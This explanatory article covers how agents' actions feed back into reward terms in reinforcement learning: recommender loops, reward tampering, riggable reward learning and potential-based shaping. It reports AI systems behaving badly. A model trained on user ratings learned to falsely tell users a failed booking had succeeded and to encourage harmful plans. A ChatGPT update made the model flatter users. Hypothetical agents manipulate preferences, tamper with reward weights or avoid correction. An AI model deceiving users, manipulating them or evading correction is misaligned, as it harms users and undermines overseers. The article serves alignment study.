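# Feedback loops between agent actions and reward terms in reinforcement learning

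## What a reward term is, and how behaviour feeds back into it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The designer writes a rule for scoring rather than specifying the right action for each situation, and training finds behaviour that scores well under that rule. Most such rules add several parts together, and the learned behaviour often changes the things those parts measure.

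Take a program that picks videos for an app. (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a Berkeley white paper on public policy for such systems, use a hypothetical app of much this kind.) The program is the agent. When a user opens the app, the agent observes the state, here that user's record of views and skips, and fills five slots with videos. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it picks. After the visit the agent receives a number, the reward:

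reward = 1 × clicks + 0.5 × topics − 10 × complaints

"Topics" counts the different topics among the five videos, so the middle part is a variety bonus. A visit with three clicks, four topics and no complaint earns 3 + 2 = 5. With one complaint, the same visit earns −5. Each of the three parts is a reward term, with its own weight and measured quantity.

Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, rather than the reward from a single visit. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k visits ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. A click ten visits away counts for about 0.90 of a click now at γ = 0.99, about 0.35 at γ = 0.9, and nothing at γ = 0.

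Large platforms score content in a similar way. The documentation for X's feed code (X, 2026) gives a formula for a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of fifteen user actions. The weights are positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. A separate step then marks down authors who appear repeatedly. The score has the same components as a reward, but it ranks content for one request and is not summed over time.

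### Why the readings move

It is natural to treat each reward term as a fixed measure of something in the world: clicks measure interest, topics measure variety, and complaints measure harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the reward function in a typical setup as "a static object". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of alignment methods, which model a person's preferences with one unchanging function even though preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system itself.

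The reward formula doesn't change, but the agent's actions change its input and can change what a given input means. For example, a click on a cookery video may initially mean that the user likes cooking, but after five months of cookery videos it may mean that the app has offered little else.

A reward term can measure something very different from what was intended. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. The study found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values. People reply to posts that anger them, the ranking counts each reply as interest, and the feed shows them more of the same. Part of the problem is that replies were a poor measure of interest from the start. The feedback comes later, when the feed gives people more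 to be angry at.

### Three routes from behaviour to reward

The agent's behaviour can affect the reward readings through the environment, the people or model that produces the reward, and the training procedure.

Advertising is a well-documented case of feedback through the environment. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studies the system that places ads on Bing's search pages. The system's placements affect clicks directly, and they also affect whether users come back and how much advertisers later bid. In one of the paper's examples, a more accurate click predictor would probably lose clicks. It would lower its estimates for the second ad on commercial searches, so more of those ads would miss the minimum score for a prominent position and move to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement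 learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a slower effect of the same kind, in which a news recommender that optimises for clicks may change how editors write headlines, although its designers modelled the supply of articles as fixed.

The complaints penalty in the video app is exposed to this too. If the agent's choices drive away the users who complain, complaints fall to zero without the app improving for anyone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news recommender whose users grew more or less loyal depending on what it showed them. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Krueger et al. stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so it shows what such a loop can do but not how common it is.

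Users also produce the reward, so the border with the second route is a little arbitrary. A workable test is whether the agent has changed what there is to measure or the person whose reactions provide the measurement. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled the second case. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises μ by a small fixed amount, and an ignored showing lowers it by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01 and μ starts at 0, the user clicks half the time at first. Once clicks outnumber ignored showings by 100, μ has reached 1 and the user clicks 73% of the time. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders on such users, each serving five items at a time. With every recommender except the one that chose at random, both the items served and the user's strongest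 interests quickly narrowed to five. This result follows largely from how the model assumes users respond. The field evidence they cite is mixed, and includes a Facebook study in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

An agent can gain reward by changing a person's preferences, even when the person objects at first. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who hates conspiracy videos until he has seen enough of them. The agent receives a reward of −100 the first time it pushes him towards them, and +100 each time after that, because the converted Bob is now doing the scoring. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards over more than two steps will always convert him. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites earlier modelling work that found a similar pattern, in which recommendations made opinions more extreme and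 extreme opinions raised engagement.

The same route exists in conversations with language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that, in simulated experiments, models trained on users' approval learned to get it through manipulation, including by encouraging self-destructive tendencies. A milder version occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to ChatGPT made the model flatter its users. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A new term can therefore do damage by reducing the influence of an old one, even if the old one's nominal weight stays the same. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how users'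 interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The third route runs through the training procedure, which uses the agent's own output, first of all as data. It needs no change in the world or in anyone's mind. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the cycle for recommenders. The system scores items and recommends the top few, users choose from these or from items they already know, and the system retrains on the choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, ran such a cycle on Amazon shopping data. Each customer's purchases became more diverse, but purchases across all customers became less diverse as demand concentrated on a few popular items. A variety bonus that counts topics per user would have increased.

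Training also judges the agent's outputs against one another. A common method for language models samples several responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage, meaning how much its reward exceeds or falls below the group's average. Many versions then divide by the spread of the group's rewards, and the two steps together are called group normalisation. *GDPO* (2026) shows that this division can erase differences in how much reward responses earn. Suppose one pair of responses earns 0 and 1, while another earns 0 and 2 because the better response also satisfies a second reward term. Without the division, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 for the first pair, and −1 and 1 for the second. With it, both pairs get the same advantages, so the extra point has no effect on the update.

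Some rewards are statistics of the agent's own output. A majority-vote reward gives a reward of 1 for the answer that most of the model's samples give, so the more often the model gives an answer, the more reliably that answer earns the reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies this kind of training with a smoothing term added to the update. Some runs began with probability distributed broadly over the answers, and others began collapsed onto one. Dividing only the advantages by the group's spread brought both kinds of run to nearly the same final state. Dividing the smoothing term as well made the final state depend on the starting point over a range of settings. How the procedure scales each part of an update can therefore matter as much as the weight the designer chose.

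### Inert terms and self-reinforcing terms

Feedback along any of these routes can make a term inert, so that deleting it would change nothing. It can also make a term self-reinforcing, so that the more the agent has already shown a behaviour, the more the term rewards it. The variety bonus can become either, depending on how the designer measures variety.

Suppose the designer notices that some users get broader feeds than others and decides to score each feed against its own record: today's number of topics minus the average over the last 30 visits. An agent that moves from two topics to four earns an extra 0.5 × 2 = 1 on the first visit. Thirty visits later the average has caught up, and the bonus reads zero, exactly as it did at two topics. Averaged over a long run with every visit counted equally, the bonus comes to zero under every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. Discounting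 rescues some of it, because the gain comes before the baseline catches up. The share of the bonus's nominal weight that survives is

1 − (γ + γ² + … + γ³⁰)/30

which is about 71% at γ = 0.9 and only 14% at γ = 0.99. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted would, without touching the bonus, switch most of it off.

Now suppose the bonus counts the topics the user clicks on, which seems like a better measure of the variety people value. The user clicks on an unfamiliar topic one time in ten at first, and three times in ten after seeing it for some weeks. The expected bonus for giving that topic a slot therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.15, tripling because the agent kept taking the same action. If a recommender happens to start with a narrow feed, the user never becomes familiar with new topics, and the expected bonus for adding one stays at 0.05. Two copies of the app with the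 same reward formula can therefore end up with different feeds, one broad and one narrow.

"No effect" has two meanings here. A reward term has no effect on the best policy if the same policies maximise the return without it, and no effect on the update if the training step is the same without it. The second reward term in the GDPO example has no effect on the update for that pair of responses, although it adds to the return. Conversely, a bonus for progress that the agent later loses can leave the best policies unchanged but still affect what the agent learns early on.

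A reward term can temporarily have no effect on the update. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, tracks groups in which every response earns the same reward. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so the reward terms contribute nothing to the update, leaving only a penalty for straying from a reference model. These groups tended to become more common during training because the rewards were coarse and the policy became more predictable.

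It can also depend on the learning algorithm, as Krueger and colleagues showed with a small test. At each step an agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs 0.5 immediately and adds 1 to the next step's reward. Constant cooperation averages 0 per step and constant defection −0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should ignore the next step and defect, and with a plain learning algorithm it did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst performers in a population of agents with copies of the best. The agents often cooperated, even though the rewards and the discount factor stayed the same. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. A designer who relies on an incentive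 staying hidden has to recheck that it does whenever the training procedure changes.

### The 2016 statement

Amodei and colleagues described the amplifying fault early and in general terms. They list feedback loops as one of six sources of reward hacking, their term for behaviour that scores well on the formal objective while defeating its purpose. In these loops, a component of the objective reinforces itself until it overwhelms or badly distorts what the designer intended.

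Amodei and colleagues, citing Bottou and colleagues, give the example of a system that displays popular ads in larger type. The larger type brings an ad more clicks, which make it more popular, so an ad with a brief burst of luck ends up permanently dominant. The designer had meant to use clicks to measure which ads were useful. Amodei and colleagues treat this feedback loop as a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

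The loop comes from the rule that sets the type size, not from any fault in the click count formula, so a reviewer who read only the objective would miss it. Amodei and colleagues thought that an obviously broken loop in an ad system would show up in testing, or would cost some revenue before someone replaced it, but that such faults could go unnoticed in a larger system. One defence they suggest is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, though it then learns nothing more about what people want. Freezing would not help with the type size, because that loop does not change the formula. Their list also does not include the opposite fault, in which feedback stops a term from having any effect.

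Anyone writing or judging an objective has to look for both cancellation and amplification, and the order of the work matters. The first step is to trace which terms the agent's actions can affect, usually with a causal diagram. The second is to test for cancellation, including penalties that the agent can undo by its own later actions, because tuning the weight of a term that does nothing is pointless. The third is to test each remaining term for amplification, which depends on the loop gain, meaning how much extra behaviour one extra unit of that behaviour produces on the next pass round the loop. The discount factor should be considered only once the loops are known, because it determines how much of each loop counts towards the return. Terms that reward making quantities equal need a separate check, because the agent can often satisfy them by lowering the higher quantity. The last step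 is to review the whole objective before training starts.

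## Tracing which terms the agent's actions can change

The first step is to find every way the agent's actions can change each reward term. A causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of a decision problem, makes this fairly mechanical. Square nodes represent the agent's actions, diamond nodes represent rewards, and round nodes represent everything else. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, except that an arrow into an action shows what the agent observes before it acts.

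*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a rule for reading these diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable, as a means to reward, only if a path of arrows runs from its action to that variable and then to a reward. Without such a path, either the agent can't affect the variable or the variable doesn't affect the reward. The proof covers a single decision, but the rule also applies to training because choosing a policy counts as one decision.

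An objective with several terms needs some extra care in the drawing:

1. Give each reward term its own diamond. A single diamond for the total hides which term a path leads to.
2. Work backwards from each diamond. Add a node for the thing the term is about, a node for the reading that the reward function receives, and a node for the reward function itself if anything can change it once training has begun.
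3. Draw the arrows, including those that run from one visit or time step to the next.
4. Trace every path from an action to a diamond, and decide whether the designer wants the term to rise in that way.

The fourth step takes judgement, because an intended path and an unintended one look the same on paper. For the video app, with its rewards for clicks and topics and its penalty for complaints, the main paths are these:

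| Term | Path from the agent's choice of videos | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | videos → clicks | Yes |
| Clicks | videos → the user's tastes → later clicks | Usually not |
| Clicks | videos → whether the user comes back → later clicks | Yes, if people come back because they liked the app |
| Topics | videos → number of topics | Yes |
| Complaints | videos → the user's annoyance → complaints | Yes |
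| Complaints | videos → annoyed users leave → fewer later complaints | No |

Most of the problems come from paths that run through later visits. The variety bonus is the least affected of the three terms, because its count depends only on the five videos. Both of the altered bonuses described earlier add a path. Counting only clicked topics lets the agent's choices affect the bonus through the user's tastes, and scoring against the 30-visit average lets them affect later bonuses through that average.

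### Cutting a path

Everitt and colleagues work through a similar system, which picks posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Posts that stir up strong emotions, for example, might make the user's next clicks easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the system would get more clicks if it could set them, but no arrow runs from the posts to opinions the user already had. The incentive therefore applies only to the user's later opinions.

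Some evidence suggests that a learner will take this route when it is available. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a Q-learning recommender's early recommendations polarised users, and its later ones succeeded more consistently by catering to the polarised tastes.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the number of clicks each post is predicted to get, instead of the number it actually gets. A separately trained model of the user's preferences makes the predictions. The system can then raise its reward by choosing posts that suit the user, but not by changing the user's opinions. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would click on with their original opinions. If its training data come from people who had already read a series of posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues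 suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a recommender example to cast doubt on this style of analysis, because an ordinary diagram leaves out some dependencies. Every node has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value, and one mechanism can depend on another. Suppose the company keeps retraining its click model on people who have spent months with the recommender. How the recommender changes people's opinions now affects what the click model rewards, even though the diagram has no path from changed opinions to reward. According to *Discovering Agents*, the path rule is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agent's own responds to anything else. This condition is strict, but a practical way to get closer to meeting it is to include the training pipeline in the diagram, showing where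 the data come from, who or what retrains each model, and how often.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the predicted-clicks remedy. They keep the original reward but compute it as though some chosen part of the world had developed without the agent's influence. They intend this for "delicate state", such as a person's political beliefs, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

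Their illustration is an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long path earns 1, because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes and collects 10. The modified agent scores each plan as if the person stayed put, so the short path leads nowhere, pushing gains nothing, and it settles for 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified agent does take the short path, so it still responds to changes in the world. (A penalty for pushing people into rivers would also work here. The method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty.)

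Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had simulated. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty. The modified recommenders were about as accurate as the ordinary one, and users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly. In this simulation, users grow fonder of whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their preferences somewhat. An accurate one changed them faster because it showed users the same topics more often.

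Cutting a path removes the reward for influencing something, but the agent may still influence it as a side effect. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the side effect does. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if unmotivated influence is unlikely to do harm, and they concede that stability is hard to prove.

An arrow in these diagrams means that one thing may affect another, but the effect could be tiny or zero. A missing path can therefore rule out an incentive (given the conditions above), while a path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagrams also don't show how strong one incentive is relative to another, so the designer needs numbers to compare them.

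### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

The diagram of the video app doesn't need a round node for the reward function, because choosing a video doesn't edit the scoring code. An agent with wider powers might be able to tamper with the code or the sensors that feed it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the formula, its weights or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the formula alone and falsifies its inputs. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Neither category includes an agent that merely exploits a badly written formula, and the remedies below don't address that problem.

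Tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning something worth doing for the sake of reward, when the agent can tamper and doing so increases the reward it observes. In a diagram, this appears as a path from an action to a reward that passes through either the reward function or the link between the world and the sensor reading.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. At each step the reward is

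reward = w₁ × diamonds in the goal + w₂ × rocks in the goal

where each weight is either +1 or −1. The weights start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Stepping on one of two special squares flips the corresponding weight, and visiting the user's square sets both weights correctly. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The correct weights pay at most 1 per step and the initial weights at most 2, but an agent that flips the diamond weight and collects everything gets 3. A standard agent will do exactly that.

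The remedy, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to evaluate its plans by its current reward function. It scores every future state with the weights in force now, whereas a standard agent uses whatever weights will be in force when it reaches that state. Under the initial weights, flipping the diamond weight and collecting everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while collecting only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent no longer gains anything by flipping the weight.

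This has a downside, because weights sometimes change for good reasons. If the user corrects them halfway through, the agent may have to remove rocks it has just carried into the goal area. The designer has to decide how the agent should treat such changes when planning, and both of the obvious options have drawbacks.

One answer is to let the agent foresee that its later actions will follow different weights. It then has a reason to preserve the present weights, since changed weights would lead it to undo its own work. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The other answer is to have the agent plan as if today's weights will govern everything it does later. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the weights and the agent gathers diamonds as intended. But because it wrongly assumes the weights won't change, it can't prepare for a correction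 it ought to expect, and it won't protect its reward function from accidents.

The choice of learning algorithm may determine whether the agent takes future changes to its reward into account, without the designer noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore these changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally account for them.

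Evaluating plans by the current reward function also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that its score for a future state depend only on that state, not on which reward function is in force by then. If other agents could read the reward function, for instance, an agent might rewrite it to look cooperative. For the agent that foresees changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction just to learn from the user's reaction.

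None of this stops input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, its reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its view. The current reward function gives the maximum reward to a view full of fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prefer to score the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has added fake diamonds to its view can still have accurate beliefs about where the real ones are, because it needs those beliefs to predict what it will see once the fakes are removed. However, the reward function then has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and in a neural network they may be a long list of numbers that is hard to read.

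### Rewards that the agent learns while pursuing them

An incentive much like the one to tamper can arise even when the designer has invited the agent to ask what it should do. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function and maximise it at the same time.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two rewards is the right one. The easy reward would be worth 10 to it and the hard reward 2, and the evidence is even. If the agent asks a neutral question, it can expect

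0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

If it asks a leading question that gets the answer "easy" 90% of the time, it can expect

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

If asking the leading question carries a penalty of 1, the agent still prefers to ask it, since the expected reward is 8.2 rather than 6. Yet the penalty leaves the agent worse off under either reward, with 9 instead of 10 if the answer is "easy" and 1 instead of 2 if the answer is "hard". An agent that was only trying to find out the right reward would never accept this penalty, but this agent does because it treats the answer as another outcome to improve.

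Before subtracting the reward lost by asking it, the gain from the leading question is the difference between the two rewards times the shift in probability: (10 − 2) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 3.2. The incentive to ask disappears if the question can't shift the answer, or if the agent would do equally well under both rewards. A designer could try to make the agent do equally well by rescaling the rewards, but would need to know in advance how well it can do at each task.

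Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function, which is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the process could produce. The leading question changes that average from an even mixture to one that is 90% easy, so the process is riggable. They call a process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can only gather evidence about those facts.

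Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Evidence about a fixed fact can change the agent's beliefs, but no policy can shift them in a chosen direction on average. The converse is false, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it is supposed to earn 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. Whether or not it does, there is a one-half chance that its reward function favors a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

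An agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward under every reward function it might learn, unlike the agent with the leading question. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best policies, by allowing a richer set of possible environments. The reward functions in that construction can be odd mixtures that nobody intended, so the result offers designers little reassurance.

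Armstrong and colleagues also ran Q-learning agents on a twelve-square grid, where money gives a reward of 10 to an agent that should become a banker and a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 to one that should become a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent can learn its career by visiting either its mother or its father, and the researchers count the mother's answer as correct.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it continued to give the two careers equal weight, so it counted the money at half value and calculated its reward as 4.9. By the correct reward it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent asked the father because he was closer. This process is unriggable because the odds are even whichever parent the agent asks. The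 agent expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard.

A second set of agents did better, earning 5.0 with the independent parents. They pursued the reward that the process would have produced if they had followed a fixed default policy, which in this grid was to walk straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

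The construction works for any learning process, but the agent has to predict what would have happened, and the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. There is a real tension here, because people usually want to be able to modify it. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on tampering, add that an agent of this kind may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. An agent with an uninfluenceable reward may also be too keen to learn it, to the point of forcefully interrogating the user. (A majority-vote reward goes to the other extreme, since the agent's own answers decide which answer is right.)

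### Evidence from people's feedback

When people supply the reward, the agent can usually affect both what they think and what they see. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, looked for an objective that avoids this problem. They compared eight ways of choosing which version of a person should do the scoring and found that every one either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

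Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences can give the agent a reason to stop those preferences from changing, although it seems the safest option and resembles evaluation by the current reward function. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him believing in them and to pull him back if he starts to lose interest. This scoring can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he would later rate that life at −10 per step.

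Scoring by final preferences is worse because it gives no weight to the person's earlier objections. One of Carroll and colleagues' proposals allows influence only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this test. Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either, because a shorter horizon removes some incentives and creates others.

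The preceding arguments concern small invented cases. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained real language models, though on simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it hold four kinds of short conversation: therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the highest-rated ones more likely and replies like the lowest-rated ones less likely. The set-up had 128,000 different opening situations.

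Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. A diagram of this set-up has a path from the reply to the user's belief about the booking, and then to the rating, without passing through an actual booking.

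In the therapy conversations, the experimenters varied the share of users who would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while it behaved well with everybody else. An average over all users would hardly show this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original.

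Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to improve the therapy conversations but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before they became training examples helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the lies, but the model began to influence its ratings by talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

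The study's obvious weakness is that all its users were simulated. The experimenters prompted them to give gameable ratings, and they describe the set-up for risky advice as unrealistic. The study provides good evidence about the effects of training on gameable ratings, but little evidence about how many people give them. It also covers only conversations of one or two turns, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show much.

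The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added a ratings term among other changes, involved real users. ChatGPT had 500 million of them a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. The standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and started to restore the old version on Monday.

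OpenAI says the measures in its user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward term also used. Flattery raises both the reward and the trial result through these ratings, so a good result couldn't show whether users were rating the help or the flattery. A launch test for sycophancy might have distinguished the two, but OpenAI didn't have one. A designer who has identified an unintended path to a reward term should check that term with a measure that path doesn't affect.

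OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the ratings term removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that term. The update was live for only a few days. The case shows that a ratings term may help push a model towards flattery, but not that flattery and ratings had begun to reinforce each other over repeated rounds of training.

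### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Much of the theory above describes what an agent would do if it set out to maximise reward. Some alignment researchers object that most trained agents won't have that aim. On their view, training uses reward to adjust the policy, strengthening whatever led up to the reward. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin learns to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it over. If it later works out that pressing a certain button delivers the reward, it still has no habit of pressing it, because it has never earned reward that way. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would retrain the robot into something that no longer tidies up.

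Certain learning algorithms have been proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. The proofs assume that the agent tries every action often enough, including the disastrous ones, which an agent in the real world doesn't do.

This objection most weakens predictions of deliberate tampering. A path from an action to the reward weights shows that tampering would increase the agent's reward, but not that a trained agent will look for the opportunity. The same applies to the agent that gives up reward to ask a leading question. The Q-learning agents in Armstrong and colleagues' grid did find such policies, but they had only twelve squares to explore and plenty of time.

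Conclusions that depend only on reinforcement still hold. The language models that Williams and colleagues trained didn't have to want high ratings. They produced varied replies at random, some of which happened to mislead the user and earn a better rating, and training made those replies more common. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. When the experimenters had models from the therapy setting think before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive, though Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer. Diagrams can also still be used to rule out incentives. If no path runs through a variable to the reward, changing that variable brings no extra reward, so training doesn't reinforce an action for changing it.

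The objection concerns agents whose training adjusts the policy directly. It is weaker for an agent that searches through possible plans and scores each one with an explicit reward function, because that agent does aim at reward. Evaluation by the current reward function makes the most sense for this kind of agent. Language models are a harder case because their training before reinforcement learning includes a great deal of text about rewards and tests. They may already produce reasoning about how to score well, which reinforcement learning could strengthen, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

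Someone reviewing an objective can use this to decide which unintended paths to deal with first. The most urgent are those the agent could stumble on during ordinary training, such as a soothing lie about a failed booking. A path that increases the reward only after a long, deliberate plan can wait, unless the agent makes such plans.

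## Testing whether a term cancels out

A path from the agent's actions to a reward term shows that the agent can change the term's readings, but the change may still have no net effect. Some terms later subtract whatever they added earlier, so no policy gains an advantage from them. Others drop out of the training update because every response scores the same on them. The return and the update need separate checks because a term can cancel out of one but still affect the other.

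### How a difference of scores cancels

Designers often add a reward for progress when the real reward comes late. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that this failure prompted the theorem that now guides the design of such rewards.

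Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that an agent can't exploit by circling. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ pays

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bicycle's score is 0 at the start, 0.5 halfway, 1 beside the goal, and 0 after the episode ends. The shaping rewards for the three moves of a successful ride are 0.45, then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, then 0 − 1 = −1. Their discounted sum is 0.45 + 0.36 − 0.81 = 0. A rider who falls off on the first move also gets a total of 0.

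Writing out the discounted payments shows why:

- Step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line cancels the second part of the next. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task with bounded scores, the first part of the sum, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to 0 as T grows. In a task that ends, the designer makes it 0 by giving every final state a score of 0. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so adding the term doesn't change which policies are best.

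Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of reward for moving between states may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A term that fails the test might still be harmless in a particular environment, but this isn't guaranteed.

Bahrpeyma corrects the misreading that the theorem makes the rewards around a loop sum to zero. With γ at 0.9, an agent that goes from score 1 to score 0 and back receives −1 and then 0.9, for a discounted total of −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. Standing still at score 1 for the same two steps gives −0.1 − 0.09, also −0.19, so the agent gains nothing by going round the loop instead of waiting.

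Whether cancellation is good news depends on what the term is for. A term that only guides learning ought to cancel. But suppose the designer of the video app wants variety for its own sake, and decides to reward improvement in it:

0.5 × (γ × topics this visit − topics last visit)

This is potential-based shaping with 0.5 times the last visit's topic count as the score. It doesn't change which policy is best, and neither would raising the weight from 0.5 to 50. An impact penalty, which subtracts reward when the agent changes the world relative to a baseline, can cancel in much the same way if undoing the change adds that reward back.

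### Leaving out the discount factor

Many designers write the progress reward as the plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It looks like a harmless simplification, but it is a different reward:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

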